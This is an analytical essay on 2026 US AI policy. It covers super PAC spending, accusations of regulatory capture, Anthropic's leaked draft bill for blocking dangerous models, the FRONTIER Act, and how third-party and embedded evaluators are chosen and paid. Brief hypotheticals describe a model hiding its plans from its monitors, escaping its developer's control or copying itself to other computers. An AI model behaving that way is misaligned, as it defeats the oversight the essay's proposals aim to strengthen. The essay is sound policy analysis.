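Illinois's SB 315 already lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, provided that standard requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's. A company that objects only to the inconvenience of following several state laws could therefore ask Congress for a federal version of SB 315.

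### Money for elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI in 2026. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Known funding | $50.8 million in 2025, and more in 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026, including money for its nonprofit |
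| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit; Dario Amodei, $1 million to a super PAC |
| The Bores campaign | Over $8.1 million against | About $15 million for |

The figures come mainly from Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026), Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) and Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

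When it announced its second donation of $20 million in July, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither donation could be used to influence elections. The money funds Public First Action, a nonprofit that educates the public and promotes AI policy. But a donation that covers a group's education work can free other donors' money for elections. Amodei's personal donation of $1 million had no such restriction, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

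Neither side has been fully open about its donors. Public First Action has received about $30 million from undisclosed sources, according to the tracker *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

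The most expensive fight was over Bores himself, who ran for Congress in New York City and lost the Democratic primary in June. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the two networks' spending on that race at $21.3 million, slightly less than Stan's figures imply. It's hard to call the result a victory for light regulation, since the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety.

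AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham in South Carolina, who lost. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

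But election results may not reflect all of the donors' influence. Sledge compares the AI networks to a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish its opponents and reward its allies. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, which would be a success for the donors.

The donations also show why it is misleading to treat "the industry" as having a single position. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's audit law, while its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a network that wants federal law to override state laws. Brockman was giving his own money, and he may see state laws as a temporary step towards a national standard. But Illinois legislators had good reason to ask which position OpenAI would defend in Washington.

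### David Sacks and Jack Clark

The best-known accusation of capture in AI policy dates from October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, wrote in an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear" that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. 404 Media quotes him calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". Clark wanted companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

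On 14 October David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and cryptocurrency adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

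Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic, and Amodei published a rebuttal emphasising his agreement with Vice President Vance (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

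Sacks was right that Anthropic supported state regulation and described AI in frightening terms. His claim about Anthropic's responsibility is much weaker. R Street Institute counts more than 1,500 AI bills in state legislatures in about a year, far more than one company could plausibly have caused. California had enacted SB 53 only 15 days before his post, and the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its requirements. If Sacks meant other bills that would burden start-ups, he needed to name them and show how Anthropic had promoted them.

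Sacks also did not show that Anthropic's fear was a strategy. That seems unlikely, given the evidence that Amodei worried about AI long before he had a company, but Anthropic could still profit from a sincere fear. For example, its July 2026 statement asks for tighter limits on selling advanced chips abroad and for action against "distillation attacks", in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a better one. Both measures could improve national security, but they would also protect Anthropic from competitors, so they support Sacks's suspicion better than anything in SB 53 does.

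### Reverse regulatory capture

Opponents of regulation can also profit from accusing others of capture. A company that would have to spend $50 million complying with a safety law can save that money by persuading voters that the law is a plot by its rivals. Some writers call this reverse regulatory capture. It works best on people who already distrust big companies, because they may reject a rule that those companies dislike while believing they are opposing the companies.

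The R Street Institute has warned that incumbents may use safety rules to hold back smaller firms. It also signed a letter against the RAISE Act, reproduced in its *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*. The other signatories included NetChoice and Chamber of Progress, which represent large technology companies. These trade groups would have had little reason to oppose the act if it had favored incumbents.

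R Street may still sincerely believe its argument, since a think tank can agree with a trade group without working for it. If one side calls a law capture and the other calls that complaint reverse capture, the accusations could continue indefinitely without anyone reading the law.

### Asking everyone the same questions

It is fairer to ask every speaker what would change their position, who pays them, and who would gain if they got their way.

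| Speaker | Who pays? | Who could gain? | What should change their position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers and investors | Anthropic, if a rule suits it better than its rivals | Evidence that a rule it supports burdens rivals without making AI safer |
| Leading the Future | Technology investors and executives | AI companies that would escape state rules | A strong federal law that gives companies one set of rules |
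| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei and undisclosed donors | Anthropic, as well as a public that wants safeguards | Evidence that the safeguards don't reduce serious harm |
| David Sacks | His investments and political allies, as well as any public salary | Start-ups, their investors and the administration | State laws that exempt start-ups |

The last question is the most useful because answering it means comparing people's stated reasons with their actions. Sacks said he was worried about start-ups, so a law that largely exempts them should have reassured him. Protecting start-ups was evidently not his only aim, since he went on to back Innovation Council Action, a group that planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

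If Congress considered a federal law with audits as strict as Illinois's, support from the Leading the Future network would show that its donors really do object to the patchwork of state laws. If they opposed it, the patchwork was probably never their main complaint.

Anthropic can easily endorse a law with a $1 million fine, but it would be harder for the company to support a rule that could keep its best model off the market while a rival's stayed on sale. Anthropic has asked for governments to be able to block dangerous models, which none of the three state laws allows. No American regulator has that power yet, so nobody knows how Anthropic would respond to an order to hold back one of its own models.

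## A leaked bill and what makes safety rules hard to capture

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's draft bill for blocking dangerous AI models, which the company had been circulating among a few congressional offices. When Anthropic released the policy framework behind the draft in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. But the safety advocates who attacked the draft in October complained that its rules were too weak.

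### What the draft would let the government do

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, lists three conditions that a risk would have to meet before the government could block a model's release or use:

1. It is foreseeable and imminent.
2. It involves more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury for more than 50 people.
3. It comes from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

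The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model. No other agency or official could suspend it.

No AI incident that companies have publicly disclosed would have met these conditions, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026). That isn't necessarily a fault, since a power to ban products should be for rare emergencies. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. If tests showed a model hiding its plans from its monitors just as its developer was about to let it build the next three generations of models, any catastrophe might still be a year away, and a judge could reasonably decide that it wasn't imminent. But the best time to prevent it would be then, while people still understood the systems.

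Anthropic took the figures of $1 billion and 50 people from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company has to plan for. Planning for a risk that turns out to be small is little burden. In the draft, however, the same figures determine when the government may act at all.

Anthropic's June framework would cover any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 calculations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Huxiu thinks only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI currently qualify. The spending test would let the framework cover a rich company with nothing on sale, which the state laws do not.

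### The FRONTIER Act

Congress already had a bill on the same subject, the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft in June and introduced the bill in July. The privacy association IAPP noted that the draft came soon after Illinois legislators passed SB 315 and would greatly expand the Illinois idea of outside audits.

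The table compares the two bills. An asterisk marks details from the June discussion draft, which may have changed by July. These details come from Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and, for the harm thresholds, the anonymous site Your AI Reference (2026).

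| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures* |
| Who evaluates | Outsiders who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Outsiders who need a licence and have to meet set standards |
| Who pays | The developer can, if the fee doesn't depend on the result | The developer hires its auditors* |
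| What evaluators do | Assess catastrophic risks, and report an imminent one within 72 hours | Check every six months that the developer follows its safety plan, with full access to records, staff and systems* |
| Main reported sanction | A court order blocking a model | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day* |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overrides them, and also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Overrides most of the same laws, for three years*, without the ban on suspensions |

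The fines are much larger than those in the state laws. A single violation lasting a year could cost $365 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million for a first violation in New York or Illinois.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the federal rules in the June draft of the FRONTIER Act did not justify stopping states from passing their own safeguards. So an advocate could consider the FRONTIER Act better than Anthropic's draft and still oppose both.

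### What safety advocates objected to

In the most detailed criticism, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is. A court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. Commerce would also have to make its own detailed case, separate from any evaluator's report.

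The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it doesn't require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. Suppose a three-month ban would cost a developer $1 billion, and the model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, five times the cost of the ban, but the draft only requires the court to consider the $1 billion. A sensible judge might count the $5 billion anyway, but the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had left it out on purpose.

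Hashim also objects that the draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. With state laws overridden, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Anthropic's Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might come in 2027, and Congress can take years to pass a law. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law overriding many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that "can evolve in time".

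Hashim does praise the draft's rules on companies' own security. He also counts its provisions on models that escape containment and on the risks of automated AI research as improvements on the FRONTIER Act. The provisions on automated research are especially relevant to an intelligence explosion.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied on X within a few days. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes much of the reply and argues with it point by point.

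Cimino said federal policymakers had asked what Anthropic's June framework would look like as a bill, so the company put its ideas into legislative language. Some newer ideas, such as slowing the pace of AI development, weren't ready to include. Mowshowitz accepts that a negotiating text needn't contain everything its author wants. But he thinks an opening offer shows what a company would settle for, and Anthropic was still offering this one in September.

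Cimino's largest concession was on preemption. Anthropic had said since 2024 that Congress should override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. The draft already allowed state laws on child protection, whistleblowers and liability. Anthropic would now revise it to make clear that states could also set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

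Cimino mostly defended the draft's approach to blocking models. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace dangers, but he also wanted to prevent abuse of that power. He agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz replied that a court can balance harms against benefits for ordinary dangers like those in workplaces, but a mistake with advanced AI might be permanent. He added that even in workplace cases, a court can issue a temporary order before hearing from the employer.

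Cimino also thought it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds.

Amodei gave a different account on 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). He confirmed that congressional offices had asked for the text, but said that the team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document and had made the preemption language too broad. He also said that he hadn't read it, that Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed, and that he would join its lobbying in the coming months.

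Although the head of a large company could plausibly not have read a draft bill, Amodei had published long essays on how governments should regulate AI, and legislators who received the draft would naturally have assumed it expressed his views. The episode resembles the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. In his essays, Amodei asked for a regulator with strong powers, while the people who deal with Congress were circulating a text that would have made those powers hard to use.

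### Four explanations

Huxiu argues that the draft is a barrier to entry. The leading companies already have safety teams and outside testers, while a newcomer that crossed the thresholds would have to pay for all of this at once. Huxiu adds that Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI in business subscriptions, by 41% to 39.5%, and could use its reputation for safety to win government contracts.

However, the rules apply to a newcomer only once it is very large. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would add 2% to a $1 billion research budget. Evaluators who certify themselves and compete on price would lower that cost further. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would do better to push for expensive audits by licensed experts, which the FRONTIER Act requires.

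Huxiu also finds the timing suspicious, because the draft became public between an investor day and Anthropic's share sale. But Politico chose when to publish it, so the date isn't evidence of Anthropic's plans unless someone shows that the company arranged the leak.

The draft looks more like an attempt at corrosive capture. It would have replaced state laws, including Illinois's requirement for yearly audits from 2028, with federal rules weaker than those in a bill already before Congress. But it would have been stronger than current law in some ways, because it would have created a federal route to a court order, which the state laws lack, and required outside evaluations nationwide. Congress hasn't passed it, so at most the company tried and failed to capture the law.

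A third explanation is that Anthropic was afraid of the government. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for surveillance and lethal weapons. Huxiu reports that the administration then banned Claude across the government and labelled the company a national security risk, and that Anthropic won in court only after heavy losses. The Commerce Department also placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable model over a vulnerability. The legal research group LawAI writes that the controls were in practice an order to withdraw the model from the public entirely, and calls this a de facto licensing system.

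A company with that history would want a judge between itself and the Commerce Department, and to stop other agencies from acting alone. Anthropic had expressed this worry before anyone criticised the draft, when its June framework asked for enforcement "with teeth" together with safeguards against misuse of that power. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted at the time that the company was fighting the Pentagon in court.

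The draft would also restrict the states, which fear of Washington can't explain. Cimino says this is because some members of Congress won't vote for an AI law unless it limits regulation somewhere. The draft also might not prevent another dispute like those Anthropic had been through. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy Claude, since that wouldn't suspend it. Cimino says the draft leaves export controls in place, so a court would have to decide whether an export rule that forces a company to withdraw a model counts as suspending it.

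The last explanation is poor drafting. It fits the preemption clause, which both Cimino and Amodei have admitted was wrong. It is a weaker explanation for the rules on blocking a model, which Cimino called a reasonable balance. We would also expect some honest mistakes to hurt Anthropic, but nearly all the ones critics found helped it. However, critics were looking for mistakes that helped Anthropic, and the stricter rules on security and automated research would have burdened the company.

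Fear of the government and careless drafting together explain most of the text, without a plot against smaller companies. But a clause that protects Anthropic from a vindictive official also protects reckless companies when an official is conscientious, so Anthropic's reasons for writing it, however understandable, would not make the public safer.

### What Amodei proposed in November

The month after the leak, Amodei suggested in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* five principles for AI legislation. The leaked bill covers the first two at least partly, and the other three much less.

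| Principle | What the leaked draft has |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | Assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Testing and auditing | Outside evaluators, who certify themselves |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside evaluators, but the idea of embedding them came later than the June framework |
| Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement | Rules on the risks of automated research |
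| Pacing the frontier of AI | Left out as too new |

The fourth principle addresses the main argument for danger, because a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would apply inside the company, before any customer saw a model. The essay also proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days for new models, compared with Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days.

The shorter wait isn't necessarily hypocritical, because by premise 4 of the case for danger, a company that waited 90 days alone would lose customers, and its rivals' models would still reach the public. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 roughly shows how much more caution Anthropic says it would accept under a law than it practises without one.

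Amodei also describes how Anthropic's example is supposed to improve the rest of the industry. He tells new employees who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few do this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He acknowledges that this works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

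Competition for staff might well spread practices that researchers like, such as publishing safety work. It is less likely to spread a 90-day wait, because many researchers also want their work released. Amodei's turn to legislation suggests that he no longer expects this competition to be enough.

### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator's fee couldn't depend on what it found. This would prevent an obvious bribe, but Charlie Bullock of LawAI has pointed out that evaluators without licences would still compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". If one evaluator takes eight weeks and finds ten faults, and another takes two weeks and finds three, a developer in a hurry will hire the second. So even when fees are fixed in advance, evaluators have a reason to work quickly and find fewer faults, because it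 helps them get next year's contract.

A rule would be harder to capture if a public agency licensed the evaluators, assigned them to developers at random and paid them from a levy on the industry. Developers would still pay for the evaluations, but they couldn't reward a lenient evaluator or dismiss a strict one.

An experiment in a different industry supports this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a 2013 article by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a test of new rules for auditors who measure factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Some factories chose and paid their own auditors as usual, while others had auditors assigned at random and paid from a central fund. Inspectors also rechecked some of the assigned auditors' readings. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and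 the factories they audited polluted less.

Measuring smoke is much easier than finding out whether an AI system is deceptive, and Gujarat had plenty of auditors to choose from. Only a few organisations can evaluate the most advanced models, so a random draw might assign a hacking specialist to study biological weapons. The other drawback is political, since an agency that grants licences can refuse them to evaluators it dislikes. A company in Anthropic's position has reason to fear this. Publishing the licensing criteria and letting rejected evaluators appeal would reduce that danger but cause some delay.

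### Who can stop a release, and who has to prove what

Suppose evaluators raise concerns about 20 models a year, one of which is dangerous, and each case takes three months to settle. If the government has to prove danger before it can block a model, the dangerous one is in use for three months. If the developer has to prove safety before release, 19 harmless models are each delayed by three months.

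For most products, the delays would be the worse problem, because a company can recall them if they turn out to be faulty. But a developer can't recall an AI model after the public has downloaded it or it has copied itself to other computers. This is a reason to make developers prove that their safeguards are good enough, but only when a release would be hard to reverse or an evaluator has found a serious fault. Other models could go on sale as usual.

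Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to act first and argue afterwards. He points out that it can already do so in practice, as the Fable case showed, but by improvised means that he thinks harmed relations with American allies. One way to make this power lawful and limited would be to let the agency block a release for 14 days on its own authority. After that, the release could go ahead unless a court had extended the ban. The court would have to weigh both the harm from releasing the model and the harm from blocking it.

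A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $1.9 billion in two weeks. Delaying one model for that long would lose it much less, since its older models would stay on sale. The risk of abuse is more serious. An official could use the threat of a 14-day ban to demand something unrelated, such as access for the military. The law could require the agency to publish its reasons, and could forbid a second ban without new evidence, but it can't do much about threats that officials make in private.

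### Rules that can change

Anthropic's draft would protect companies from an agency that kept adding requirements, but its rules would also go out of date very quickly. The share of Anthropic's research that AI did with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026, so a testing standard that suited the company in March might have missed much of what mattered by August.

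Congress could instead set the goal in law, such as keeping the chance of a catastrophe below some level, and require the agency to review the technical standards every six months. Companies would then have a reason to lobby at each review, in technical meetings that few journalists attend. To make this lobbying harder to hide, the agency could publish every request and explain why it accepted or rejected it. Researchers could compare the requests with the resulting standards, as Bores's bill allowed them to do in New York. Companies would lose some certainty, and the agency would need staff who understand the tests.

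An expiry date also makes legislators revisit a law if they want to keep it. The June version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws for only three years, after which states could make rules again unless Congress acted. A company that wanted to keep federal preemption would then have to get a new law passed, which is usually harder than blocking one. But three years is a long time in AI, and a good federal standard with the same expiry date would lapse too.

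### Letting states go further

A federal law can set a minimum and let states go further, or it can set a single standard that states may not exceed. A minimum is harder to capture, because weakening the federal rules doesn't weaken state rules in California or New York. A lobbyist who wants weaker rules everywhere also has to win in every state that would set its own rules.

Separate state rules also cost more to follow. If five states each demanded their own audit of the same model, developers would pay five times for much the same information, and evaluators would have less time to study other models. Congress could require states to accept any audit that met the federal standard but let them ask additional questions. States could then respond to new dangers without repeating the whole audit.

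The political drawback may be larger. If Cimino is right that some legislators won't support a bill without limits on state regulation, then insisting on a federal minimum could mean having no federal law. Someone who thinks the states are doing well might accept that, but someone who expects an intelligence explosion in the next year or two might prefer a strong federal standard with temporary preemption, especially since most states have no law on advanced AI.

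### Evaluators who work inside the company

Embedded evaluators can see how a company trains its models and uses them internally, which an auditor who arrives after the work is finished may miss. Most of the danger in an intelligence explosion could arise during that training and internal use. But embedded evaluators also work beside the people they are supposed to judge, and they depend on the company for access, desks and information.

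Karpf thinks the arrangement will fail because of pay. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and its competitors offer top engineers tens or hundreds of millions. If evaluators earn similar salaries from the same investors, they have a stake in the company's success. If they earn $80,000 for similar work, a fifth as much, they will eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic, and until then they won't want to make enemies there.

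Karpf rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, whom the government requires and backs with the threat of large fines. He thinks Amodei's plan is closer to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its books. Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic could take away any authority the evaluator METR has over it.

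Karpf wrote in September, before the companies announced their terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) answer part of the criticism.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is embedded | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Employee-like for METR's six; less for other evaluators | Within a scope agreed with each assessor |
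| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's reports; its other evaluators have more limited rights | Assessors publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and request delays |

METR's right to publish gives a company a reason to fix a serious fault before METR can describe it in public, even if METR can't order the company to do anything. Arthur Andersen, by contrast, had a lucrative client to lose and kept quiet about a great deal. OpenAI also has four assessors, so one lenient assessor can't hide a problem that another is free to investigate.

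But publication doesn't solve the problem of pay or future jobs, and neither company's terms are law, so Gyges's point about authority still stands. Six people also can't follow everything in a company where AI writes most of the code. They have to decide what to look at, and they depend on employees to tell them where the problems are. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, some employees may be afraid to do that.

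Karpf's dilemma about pay is real if the company decides what evaluators earn. A levy could pay them well without giving the company that power. Thirty evaluators at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, or 0.03% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion. A law could also forbid evaluators to own shares in a company they assess or to work for it for two years afterwards.

A two-year ban would have the bigger drawback. AI safety is a small field, and some of the best evaluators would refuse a job that shut them out of the leading laboratories for so long. People who had recently left a laboratory would be useful evaluators because they know where to look for faults, but they might go easy on former colleagues. The law could let them assess their former employer's competitors, which would use their expertise without requiring them to judge people they had worked with.

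Evaluators would also need a way to report danger without the company being able to delay the report. If AI research ran ten times faster than today, a 30-day delay in publishing a report would cover about ten months of progress at the current pace. Anthropic's leaked draft, for all its weaknesses, has a good rule for this, which would require evaluators to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk within 72 hours. If a law applied that duty to embedded evaluators and extended it to serious risks that weren't yet imminent, the government could learn of a fault in time to act, even if the company was still arguing about what to redact from the public version.
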